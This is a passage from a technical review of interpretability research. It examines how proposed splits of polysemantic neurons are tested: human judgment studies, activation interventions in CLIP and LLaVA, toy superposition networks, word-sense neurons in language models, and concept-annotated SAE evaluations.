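A gap of 0.2 means more in CLIP than in DINOv2 because CLIP's embeddings are closer together, so its scores span a narrower range. Over all 1,000 pairs, each encoder's scores matched people's judgments about 81 percent of the time. So although CLIP and DINOv2 group pictures differently, this study gives no reason to prefer either as a substitute for human judges.

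The overall figure probably overstates agreement for ordinary pairs of units, because Pach and colleagues deliberately included many pairs with large gaps in score. In one of the SAEs they used, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.17, so two units chosen at random would typically differ by less than 0.2. For such pairs, agreement would probably be closer to two thirds.

The annotators also compared different units rather than different ways of splitting one unit. The question, like the scores, favours units whose images look alike in every respect.

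### Counting themes

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues recruited more than 218 people through Mechanical Turk to test the scores in SemanticLens. For the polysemanticity score, they showed participants the 20 image patches that most activated a neuron and asked whether they saw one, two, or three or more distinct themes, or no common theme. They told participants that a theme could be an object, a scene or something abstract, such as a colour, shape or texture. The neurons came from the penultimate layers of three ResNets.

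The researchers compared the answers with three measures: their polysemanticity score, clarity, and the increase in clarity after clustering, which they adapted from PURE. The polysemanticity score generally matched people's answers significantly better than the other two. Across the user studies of their scores, they report correlations with human judgments above 0.74.

The formulas suggest why the measure from PURE might do worse. Suppose clustering divides a neuron's pictures into two large groups of equal size, with an average cosine of $w$ within groups and $b$ between them. Then, approximately,

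$$\text{increase in clarity}=\frac{w-b}{2},\qquad \text{polysemanticity}=\frac{w-b}{w}.$$

A neuron with $w=0.8$ and $b=0.5$ and another with $w=0.4$ and $b=0.1$ both have an increase of 0.15, but their polysemanticity scores are about 0.38 and 0.75 because the second neuron's groups have much less in common. People looking for a common theme may notice how little the groups share more than how much more coherent each group becomes.

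Filtering the human data may have raised the correlations. Each task included a control question, with pictures either from one neuron with very high clarity or from a mixture of two. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues discarded participants who answered fewer than 72 percent of these correctly, which left 85 of 108 sets of answers. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove people who see themes that the embedding model doesn't capture.

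Counting themes also doesn't show which pictures people would group together. A participant and a clustering method could both find two themes in a neuron and still divide its pictures differently.

### Finding the intruder

The questionnaire by O'Mahony and colleagues tested the parts of a split more directly. Eight participants, three of them domain experts, saw pictures for concept vectors from the layer's first eight neurons, which were chosen to avoid favouring good examples. In four questions, participants had to find an intruder among pictures for one concept vector. The intruder came from another concept vector with the same starting point, usually the same neuron. Everyone found it every time. They also agreed with 97 percent of the labels they were asked to check. The one objection came from a participant who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

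These results show that people could tell the parts apart, which would be unlikely if the method had divided the pictures at random, but they don't establish that the neurons needed splitting. People could presumably also tell scuba divers from coral, the two parts of neuron 1, although O'Mahony and colleagues regard these as related. The pictures were also chosen because they pointed most strongly along each concept vector, and some of them may not excite the original neuron much.

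*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) reports a similar but larger test. Thirty people answered ten questions, each of which showed four image segments from one concept and a fifth from another. They picked the odd one out 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. For every question about labels, more than 91 percent of participants accepted the labels others had written.

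Accepting a label is easier than thinking of one. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a stricter task, in which 72 participants had to name a set of pictures in one or two words or write "no pattern". They also looked for intruders and chose further pictures to fit a set, both of which the researchers classify as tests of plausibility.

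### Predicting what a unit responds to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants then predicted which of two new images would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Thirty people judged each unit. After practice trials with feedback, each participant completed 40 real trials and five easy ones that checked attention. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Larger networks and networks with more training data were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

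The 80 percent comes from an easy version of the task, in which the new pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Performance fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme pictures. People could recognise the kind of picture that activates a unit most, but they understood its weaker responses much less well.

The researchers released their data so that others could develop automatic scores to replace human participants. An embedding model could take the test by choosing whichever new picture was more similar to the strongly activating examples. The model would still rely on image similarity, but unlike with clarity, its answers could be wrong about the network, because the unit's activation would determine which picture was correct.

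### Two questions about the same neuron

When people judge whether a group of images belongs together, they are answering a question about the pictures. The network's responses determine which images are shown but have no further effect on the answer. Asking people to predict which image a unit will respond to is a question about the network.

Most people who saw neuron #271's dogs and windmills would probably count two themes, unless they noticed the triangles. One could instead test their predictions by asking whether a triangular road sign or a dog with drooping ears would activate the neuron more. Someone who thought the neuron had separate meanings for dogs and windmills would choose the dog, and someone who thought it detected triangles would choose the sign. Running both pictures through the network would show who was right.

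The standard version of the task would not separate these interpretations. If the new pictures were a typical dog from the top-activating set and a bowl of soup, anyone could choose the dog by matching it to the examples. People could likewise score perfectly on the neuron that responds to cats and cars, as long as the examples included both. A high score shows that people can predict a unit's response, but the unit may still have more than one meaning.

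A unit with two meanings might also get a middling score because the examples show only one of them. For instance, all nine strongly activating examples might illustrate one meaning, while the questions are split evenly between the two. If people always answer correctly for the meaning they have seen and guess for the other, they will score 75 percent. Many units could therefore be polysemantic even with an average score near 80 percent.

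To test a split, one has to compare predictions with and without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as the increase in the probability that people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new cases. Applied to a split, this could be

$$U=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pictures sorted into parts})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{same pictures unsorted}).$$

Both groups of participants would see the same pictures, so any difference would come from the sorting. A third group could see the pictures sorted at random, to check whether people do better just because the pictures are in smaller groups. The new pictures would have to be hard, since sorting can't help much if people already answer nearly every question correctly.

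### More recent studies

Prediction tasks remain in use for language models. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had 42 participants look for intruders and rate concepts, and 24 predict the model's behaviour. In recent work on image networks, people have more often judged pictures or descriptions.

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) reports three studies, each with 21 to 23 participants, who judged concepts against single images. In one task they picked the relevant concepts from a list of six, and in another they rated how well descriptions reflected what an image showed. People can do both tasks without considering how the network arrived at the concepts, so their judgments measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

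In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten CLIP neurons, each with a proposed concept. For each neuron, he asked people to name the main object, person or text in a set of images, which included artificial ones generated to excite the neuron and photographs that activated it strongly. A neuron's human score is the share of its images that people recognised as showing the concept. But only photographs of the proposed concept counted. If a neuron for Arabic text also responded to boats, photographs of boats would not lower its score, so the score is poorly suited to detecting polysemantic neurons.

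Bocini also combined three measures that don't require people: how selectively a neuron responds to its concept, how much changing its activation alters CLIP's embedding, and how stable its response is when images are distorted. This combination explained about 20 percentage points more of the variation in the human scores than selectivity alone. This is weak evidence for the combination, because selectivity was almost identical for all ten neurons and so could predict little. With ten neurons, random numbers would explain 11 percent of the variation on average.

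### When people and models disagree

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues also compared people with embedding models. They showed participants three groups of ten image patches, two from the same neuron and one from another, and asked which group was the odd one out. Participants were right 85.6 percent of the time. Treating the two groups with the most similar embeddings as the pair from the same neuron gave the right answer more than 97 percent of the time.

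Dreyer, Berend and colleagues suggest that embedding models may detect such differences better than people, although they add that Mechanical Turk workers often hurry. The researchers discarded 49 of the 108 sets of answers in this study for low accuracy or inconsistent ratings.

The embeddings did better at picking out the group from a different neuron, which counted as the correct answer whatever people thought of the pictures. If human judgment were the standard, some of the embeddings' correct answers would count as mistakes. Either way, we learn little from the result about neurons such as #271, because the two groups from one neuron came from the same ranked list of top pictures and would usually contain the same mixture of subjects. If both groups contained dogs and windmills, one could match them without knowing why the neuron responds to both.

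Zimmermann and colleagues ranked their nine networks by how closely the networks' classifications, including their mistakes, matched people's. The networks that behaved more like people did not have more interpretable units. This weakens the case for using human agreement to judge whether a split is correct, since a network may reach human-like answers through distinctions that people wouldn't make.

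An explanation that nobody can understand also seems to have failed, which supports the human standard, but the failure may lie in how researchers present the unit. In Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, people predicted units' responses much better from photographs than from artificial images generated to excite the same units. Because only the images differed, the lower scores came from the generated images and not from the units. Likewise, people might understand a confusing part of a split if researchers chose better examples.

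## Evidence from interventions: what changes when one part of a neuron is altered

In an intervention, researchers change a picture, or something inside the network, and measure the result. The result supports a split only if it reveals a difference in how the network treats the parts. If neuron #271 responded to a dog's ear pasted into a photograph, that would show only that dogs' ears excite it, which its top-activating set already suggests. Silencing an earlier unit would support the split under the upstream criterion if it removed the neuron's response to dogs and left its response to windmills intact. The split would have support under the downstream criterion if the same small rise in the neuron's activation affected later layers differently for dogs and for windmills.

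### Swapping patches

Gupta and Kumar checked the clusters behind their Polysemanticity Index by altering pictures. They chose ten layer4 channels with high index values. In each picture they found the patch that activated the channel most, pasted another patch over it, and measured the change in the channel's activation. In two of the control conditions they changed a different part of the picture instead.

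| Change to the picture | Effect on the channel's activation |
|---|---|
| Peak patch replaced by one from the same cluster | Average rise of 0.15, relative to the channel's typical range |
| Peak patch replaced by one from the channel's other cluster | Significant fall |
| Peak patch replaced by one from an unrelated channel | Significant fall |
| Same-cluster patch pasted at a random position | Almost no change at the original position |
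| Another region altered | No similar rise |

The same-cluster condition differed significantly from every control. But the test measured only the channel's own activation, so it concerns what drives the channel, not how the rest of the network uses it. Measuring the class scores too would not have helped much, because a neuron in ResNet-50's last block shifts them in fixed proportions regardless of what activated it.

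The comparison between a channel's two clusters seems closer to the question, but its result is puzzling. Both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate the channel most, so the channel should respond strongly to patches from either one, whether it has two meanings or one meaning that covers both. A fall in activation is unexpected in either case. If same-cluster patches raised the activation, the receiving pictures presumably activated the channel less than the pictures that supplied the patches, so patches from the other cluster should have raised it too.

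The surroundings may explain the fall in activation. Channel 1680, for example, responds to column-like structures and to foliage, and a patch of foliage may activate it less among columns than in its original photograph. In that case, the test shows that context affects the channel's response, which is compatible with the channel having one meaning or two.

Gupta and Kumar infer from the random-position control that a feature's location matters. However, a convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position, so it may well have responded at the new position, where they did not measure its response.

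### One direction, several concepts

Experiments on CLIP come closer to measuring what a network does with a neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a 12-layer vision transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total for every patch of the image. Attention heads carry information between patches and into one extra vector, which becomes the image's embedding.

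A neuron's direct contribution to the embedding is nearly constant from picture to picture, so it explains little. Replacing the neuron's activation with its average and observing the output is also uninformative. Many neurons encode the same thing, and other components make up for a missing one, an effect called self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated the contribution that travels from a neuron through the later attention heads to the embedding, which they call its second-order effect. Leaving out some normalisation steps, it is

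$$\phi(I)=\sum_h\Big(\sum_i p_i(I)\,a_i^h(I)\Big)\,d_h.$$

Here $p_i(I)$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$ of picture $I$, and $a_i^h(I)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to that patch. The vector $d_h$, which is the same for every picture, is the direction in which head $h$ moves the embedding when it passes on the neuron's output. The neuron's effect can therefore differ in direction between two pictures only if the heads pass on its output in different proportions.

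Replacing these effects with their averages for all neurons in layer 9 reduced CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 29.6 percent. Replacing the neurons' activations instead reduced it only to 52.3 percent, and the researchers attribute the smaller drop to self-repair.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of pictures. On the others, they could replace the effect with its average and lose little accuracy. This gives some support to studying only a neuron's strongest responses. But 2 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures is 1,000, ten times as many as in the usual set of top-activating pictures, and they ranked pictures by the size of the effect, not by activation.

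They also found that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each neuron's effect with a multiple of its main direction, plus a constant. In layer 9 that direction explained 48.2 percent of the variation in the effect, but classifying ImageNet pictures does not seem to depend on the rest.

CLIP embeds text and pictures in the same space, so one can describe a direction in that space as a weighted sum of text embeddings. For neuron #2914, the four strongest terms from a list of common words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". The neuron had its strongest effects on pictures of both cars and boats, so a picture of a boat that activates it moves the embedding towards cars as well as boats. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate pictures that CLIP misclassified, and did so more successfully than the methods they compared theirs with.

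The mixture therefore affects the network's output and is not just an impression people get from the pictures. But the same result counts against a split under the downstream criterion. If cars and boats push the embedding in the same direction, later layers are not using the neuron differently for the two.

The concepts may also be partly related. When the researchers used full descriptions of pictures instead of single words, the strongest terms for #2914 included a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit. Someone might see "luxury" in these and in the yacht and the cabriolet, but another of the terms, the neck folds of a Bullmastiff, does not fit.

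The calculation leaves out some ways the network could separate cars from boats. A neuron can influence where later heads attend and can interact with other neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse either effect.

### Splitting a neuron by the heads that read it

CLIP also has a convolutional version, which gives later components more room to use one neuron in several ways. An ordinary ResNet averages each channel, but CLIP's ResNet has dozens of attention heads that each compute their own weighted average. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) used this structure to divide a neuron's contribution to the embedding by head. They treat each neuron-head pair as a separate unit.

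The invented neuron that outputs 4.4 for both a dog's ear and a sign illustrates this division. Suppose the neuron is active at one position, and two attention heads read that position and add the neuron's output to the embedding in directions at right angles to each other. The heads give the position weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for the ear, and 0.1 and 0.5 for the sign. The neuron's contributions to the embedding are then (2.2, 0.44) and (0.44, 2.2), with a cosine of about 0.38. The neuron's output is the same both times, but its contributions point in different directions because the heads' weights depend on the rest of the image.

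Something similar seems to happen in the real network. When Bu and Gandelsman allowed each neuron only one direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7 to 66.9 percent. Accuracy was 69.0 percent with two directions per neuron and 70.0 percent with four. So reproducing the effect of these neurons takes several directions per neuron, unlike in the vision transformer.

Using one direction for each neuron-head pair gave the full 70.7 percent. Bu and Gandelsman present this as a finding, but it follows from their formula. Each pair's contribution is a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the picture, so one direction is always enough to represent it.

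The best example of a neuron-head pair that picks out a subcategory is neuron #624, which responds to butterflies, combined with head 21. The pair contributes most on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The later layers make this split, so no outside model has to decide which pictures belong together. The three strongest words in the description of the pair's direction are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", none of which concerns clothing. Perhaps the head determines when the neuron's signal counts, while the signal itself still means "butterfly".

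Butterflies and butterfly clothing are also related, so separating them is more like separating left-facing from right-facing dog heads than separating cats from cars. This shows that a split on the downstream side can divide a neuron that most people would say has one meaning.

The pairs do not always have one meaning either. Bu and Gandelsman point out mismatched pictures in the top ten for the butterfly pair and for another pair that responds to routers. They also measured how widely the embeddings of the top ten pictures were spread for each pair and each neuron, and found many more tightly grouped pairs than tightly grouped neurons. But there are dozens of times as many pairs as neurons, so the count alone is weak evidence that a typical pair is less mixed than a typical neuron.

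Their interventions removed many pairs at once. When they kept the 20 percent of pairs that contributed most strongly and replaced the rest with their averages, accuracy fell by about five percentage points. This shows that a minority of the pairs carries most of the information needed for classification, but not how removing only the butterfly-clothing pair would change CLIP's embedding of a butterfly dress.

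### Removing one object from a caption

Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE, which divides a neuron's incoming weights among subunits, to LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures in words. They altered individual parts of neurons to try to make the model stop mentioning one object in a photograph but still mention the others.

The photographs came from COCO, a collection with labelled objects. After checks, there were 2,955 pairs of a photograph and a target object, covering 37 kinds of object. For each pair, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They estimated how much each subunit contributed to the model's preference for "yes" over "no" by multiplying its activation by the gradient. They then changed the activations of the subunits with the largest positive contributions and had the model write a new caption.

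A language model judged whether the new caption still mentioned the target. To check for the other objects, the researchers searched the new caption for the COCO names that had appeared in the original caption. They ran the same test on the original neurons and on units from four types of sparse autoencoder, varying the number of units and the strength of the change. For each method, the table gives the setting with the highest product of the two success rates, and it includes a second setting for DUNE.

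| Units altered | Captions that omit the target (%) | Other objects still named (%) | Product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 69.1 | 56.3 | 38.9 |
| DUNE subunits, fewer altered | 54.1 | 67.0 | 36.2 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 52.9 | 60.4 | 31.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 47.5 | 64.0 | 30.4 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 47.7 | 59.9 | 28.6 |
| Original neurons | 55.4 | 41.3 | 22.9 |
| Archetypal SAE | 45.0 | 46.0 | 20.7 |

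Settings are best compared when they removed the target object about equally often. Changing the original neurons removed it from 55 percent of captions and preserved 41 percent of the other objects. Changing fewer DUNE subunits removed it from 54 percent and preserved 67 percent. The best autoencoder preserved 60 percent, so DUNE's advantage over it was smaller.

The intervention evidence supports the subunits better than their coherence score does, because it doesn't depend on how similar a unit's pictures are in any embedding space. But it doesn't show that later layers process the subunits differently. DUNE adds the subunits together before the next layer, so that layer receives only their sum, which carries no information about which subunit was changed. The gradient is therefore the same for every subunit of a neuron.

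In the earlier example of a triangular road sign with writing on it, the neuron outputs 8.4, of which the text subunit supplies 4.4. Setting that subunit to zero has the same effect as lowering the neuron to 4. The split is useful because it shows how much to lower the neuron at each patch, which is a lot where text drives it and very little where a triangle does. So the experiment mainly supports the upstream criterion by showing that separating a neuron's causes makes an edit more precise.

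The researchers chose the subunits anew for each photograph, so the result could occur even if no subunit represented cakes across all photographs. Having more units to choose from might also improve steering by itself. A random division of the weights served as a control for coherence and would be valuable here too, but the steering comparison does not include it.

The edits also differ in strength, which complicates the comparison. Subunits can have negative activations, so a neuron's output of 4.4 might be the sum of 6 and −1.6. Setting only the positive subunit to zero lowers the output by 6, to −1.6, while setting the whole neuron to zero lowers it by 4.4. When Bağcı and colleagues set every positively contributing unit to zero, the target disappeared from 69 percent of captions with DUNE and from 19 percent with the original neurons. Some of that gap may come from DUNE's larger edits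 rather than its more accurate subunits.

Some of the edited captions suggest that the edits remove only part of a concept, or remove other things along with it. In one, a pizza became a flatbread with the same green and red toppings. In another, suppressing the car also removed the windshield and the intersection.

### Describing a unit by what it does

Edits of this kind depend on knowing what a unit does to the output, but researchers usually describe units by the inputs that activate them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of description in four language models. Most of the units were SAE features, and 2,560 were ordinary neurons.

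To describe a unit by its outputs, they amplified it and recorded which words became more or less likely. They also used a method that needs less compute, which multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into word scores. In both cases, another language model turned the resulting list of words into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description against both the unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit, and separately two others chosen at random, while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think". A judge model then picked which of the three sets of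 text fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature activated on text about competition in business and made the model write about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". For the remaining 13, there was no clear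 relation.

So the upstream and downstream criteria can disagree about real neurons as well as invented ones. Suppose a unit responded to auctions and to price cuts, and promoted words about war in both cases. Someone looking only at its inputs might split it in two, while someone looking only at its outputs would not. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe whole units without splitting them, so their results do not show which choice would be right.

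Output descriptions can also reveal inputs that a top-activating set misses. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that had not responded to any text in a reference dataset and wrote prompts based on their output descriptions. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the model's running total (the residual stream) and 9 percent of those in its MLP layers, which contain its neurons. For 73 percent of the features that responded, the start-of-text marker followed by a single word or word fragment was enough. These are unusual inputs, and the features might respond to something else in ordinary text.

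For a neuron in the last block of ResNet-50, the equivalent of an output description is a list of the classes to which it has the largest weights. For #271, the list would show whether the neuron makes the network favour dogs, windmills or both. Researchers could read this list off the weights without intervening, but the list could describe only the neuron as a whole.

### What a successful edit leaves open

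Strong interventions can put a network into states that no real input would produce. When Bağcı and colleagues set all of the selected DUNE subunits to minus half their maximum activation, 97.7 percent of captions omitted the target, but the captions kept only 3.7 percent of the other objects. A high removal rate is weak evidence by itself, because a caption that no longer describes the picture also omits the target. The best settings for the SAEs in the table all used negative activations, which SAE units never have in normal use.

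Gur-Arieh and colleagues had similar difficulty finding amplifications strong enough to affect a language model's text without ruining it. They tried several strengths, matched by how far each shifted the model's next-word predictions. Still, even with the best descriptions, the judge picked the right text for units in MLP layers only 45 to 50 percent of the time. The descriptions may be poor, or amplifying a single unit in those layers may have too little effect on the text.

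Self-repair can also make the effect of an intervention misleadingly small. If removing one part of a neuron changes nothing, the network may not use that part, or other neurons may be doing the same job. The experiments on CLIP suggest that other neurons do this often enough to hide much of what a layer contributes.

An edit that works as intended does not show that the split behind it is the only correct one. The matching pursuit SAE, which finds its units without DUNE's method, came fairly close to DUNE on the caption test. Different splits can also lead to exactly the same edit. Suppose that removing a "dog" subunit stops a model from mentioning dogs. Dividing this subunit into one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads, then removing both, would produce identical captions, because the two add up to the original subunit. Removing only the left-facing one would be more informative.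 If the model then stopped mentioning left-facing dogs but still mentioned the others, the finer split would correspond to separate causes.

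## Evidence from tests where the right split is known in advance

Researchers usually evaluate a split of a real neuron by comparing one criterion with another. They have compared contributions with CLIP, and DINOv2 with human judges. If the two criteria disagree, as they do on neuron #271, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, but a test with a known answer can. If a neuron combines exactly two features and a method divides it into three parts, the method has made a mistake, even if the parts look coherent.

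An experimenter who builds the features into a small network knows the right split in advance. Alternatively, people can label the data, for instance by marking which birds have striped breasts, and researchers can check whether a network's units follow the labels. Labels can be used to test large, real networks, but they describe only the data. A unit that matches no label may have several meanings, or it may follow a distinction that nobody labelled.

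### Features built into a toy network

The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition have built-in features. The input $x$ is a list of feature values, most of which are zero, while the others are random numbers between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a smaller number of hidden neurons and then tries to restore it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses the toy network to test a method for dividing a network's weights, writes the output as

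$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ contains the weights from one feature to the hidden neurons, so the experimenter can read off how strongly each neuron responds to each feature.

With five features and two hidden neurons, the columns can form a pentagon. The table gives the first neuron's weights for two orientations of this pentagon, with each column having length 1.

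| Orientation | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corner on the neuron's axis | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Rotated by 36 degrees | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

In the first orientation, features 2 and 5 also excite the neuron, but only weakly. In a large sample, the inputs that activate it most would all contain feature 1, so a method that clusters those inputs would probably miss features 2 and 5. In the second orientation, features 1 and 5 excite the neuron equally. Yet both versions of the network give the same output for every input, because rotating all the columns together leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged. The number of meanings a neuron seems to have can therefore depend on an orientation that doesn't affect the network's output. This is probably less of a problem in most image networks, where each neuron's output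 passes through a nonlinear step, so a rotation would change the network's output.

The upstream and downstream criteria both find the correct split in the second orientation. Upstream, when only feature 1 or only feature 5 is present, the neuron's whole activation comes from that feature's input, so the two contribution vectors have a cosine of 0. Downstream, if the biases $b$ are low enough to keep the outputs for absent features at zero, a small rise in the neuron's activation raises only the output for whichever of the two features is present.

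The toy network therefore can't help us choose between these two criteria. They would disagree on a network built with separate inputs for left-facing and right-facing dog heads and a single output, "dog". But even with complete knowledge of that network, the experimenter would have to decide whether it had one built-in feature or two.

### Merging two known units

A more realistic test would merge two neurons from an image network into one and check whether a splitting method recovers the originals. A brief search found no study that does this.

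One way to merge two neurons would be to add their incoming weights. Suppose one responds to curves and the other to dogs' snouts. A method that divides pictures, such as PURE, should separate the pictures of curves from those of snouts, while a method that divides weights should return the two original sets of weights.

The test could expose errors that existing evaluations miss. For example, if an input has a weight of 1 in the first neuron and −0.5 in the second, its weight in the merged neuron is 0.5. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, gives each subunit between none and all of the merged weight. Its subunits would have weights between 0 and 0.5, so it could not recover 1 and −0.5. The subunits would still add up exactly to the merged neuron, so measuring the network's accuracy would not reveal the error.

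A researcher who merged two neurons would know how many causes the merged neuron had, but not necessarily how many meanings, because the two originals might detect different cases of the same thing. The merged neuron would also be a poor test of the downstream criterion unless the researcher retrained the later layers, which otherwise would not have learned to use it.

### Words with two senses

Language is convenient for tests based on labels because the same word can have unrelated meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked whether neurons that respond to both "river bank" and "financial bank" combine two concepts or only detect the word "bank". A similar question applies to neuron #271, whose pictures may share an outline while showing different kinds of object.

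Ait Hou and Hwa used sentences in which people had marked the sense of each word, and chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They paired the sentences, varying whether the chosen word was the same and whether its meaning was the same. For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the two words.

In all nine language models tested, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model (70 billion parameters), the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. The influence of the word itself weakened but did not disappear in later layers of GPT-2.

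Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at individual neurons. They counted a neuron as a "form detector" for a word if it responded steadily to that word in every sentence and much more than to other words. Separately, they measured how far each neuron's average activation differed between the word's two senses, in units of the typical variation within a sense. They called a neuron sense-blind if the difference was below 0.5 and sense-selective if it was above 2. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of the form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1 percent were sense-selective.

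The 0.1 percent is low even compared with GPT-2's neurons in general, of which about 0.8 percent were sense-selective. But some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the form detectors. A neuron that responds much more to one sense than to the other does not respond steadily to the word, so it is less likely to qualify. The true share of form detectors that ignore sense could be higher than 67.3 percent, because the sample had only about ten sentences per sense, and roughly a quarter of neurons with no real preference would exceed 0.5 by chance.

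To test whether the distinction affects the model, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages. They measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Specificity is the size of the difference between the changes for the two senses. Each group contained 142 neurons, and the test covered 53 words.

| Neurons replaced by their averages | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B | Specificity |
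|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 | 0.24 |
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 | 2.52 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that the sense-selective neurons were 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind ones, which matches the result of dividing the average of 0.66 and 2.52 by 0.24. Most of that gap comes from sense B. The result for sense A is weak, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, slightly more than replacing the neurons selective for that sense did.

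They also trained simple classifiers to identify a word's sense from each group of neurons. The classifiers were right 91.1 percent of the time with sense-selective neurons, 41.9 percent with sense-blind neurons and 68.9 percent with random ones. The high and low figures are partly expected, because the researchers had sorted the neurons by how much they differed between senses. All three groups identified the word itself about 85 percent of the time, so the sense-blind neurons carry information about which word is present but very little about what it means.

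A score based on similarity of meaning would probably count a detector of the word "bank" as polysemantic. An embedding model that represents meaning well places sentences about loans far from sentences about rivers, so the neuron's top-activating set would form two clusters. Splitting the neuron would improve the score even though it responds to one property. Among the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word form. (This figure covers only words with several senses.)

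When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for form detection, only 10.4 percent of the flagged GPT-2 neurons changed category on average across layers, which does not show that most polysemantic neurons are word detectors. They call the figure a conservative lower bound because they corrected only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

A unit that ignores sense is also not necessarily a word detector. Between 18 and 36 percent of the SAE features active on the test words were sense-blind, and Ait Hou and Hwa discuss one that did not distinguish the two senses of 232 different words. They say it encodes lexical form, but it was active on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting a particular word. It may ignore sense because it responds to so many inputs.

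The labels show that a neuron does not track a distinction people make, but they don't establish whether it should be split. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons probably represent a word before the model has resolved its meaning. Later layers could combine this signal with the context and use it differently in text about loans and text about rivers. If so, the downstream criterion might still split the neuron.

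### Comparing features with labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on embeddings from the image networks CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as belly colour, and COCO photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object.

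The first measure, the matching score, treats each feature as either active or inactive on a picture. For each label, it selects the feature whose activating pictures best match the pictures with that label, as measured by F1. F1 is high only if most pictures that activate the feature have the label and most pictures with the label activate the feature.

A label can also match up to three features together, and it counts as present if any of them is active. This rule suits a concept that an SAE has split into cases, such as left-facing and right-facing dogs, but not Klotz and colleagues' own example, a striped belly represented by one feature for stripes and another for bellies. There, both features would have to be active, because a picture that activates only one may not show a striped belly.

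A feature can match a label without representing it. In one SAE, the feature that best matched "sports ball" responded most to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of pictures that were meant to differ in only one respect. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as making a plain breast spotted, or removed one kind of object from a COCO photograph. After checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs remained.

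Their second measure, TAPAScore, uses these pairs to test whether the matched features respond to the edit:

$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether any feature matched to the added attribute is active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. The best possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

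Klotz and colleagues checked their measures and three existing ones by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score fell clearly in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a unit's pictures are in an outside model, changed little. Another existing measure was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

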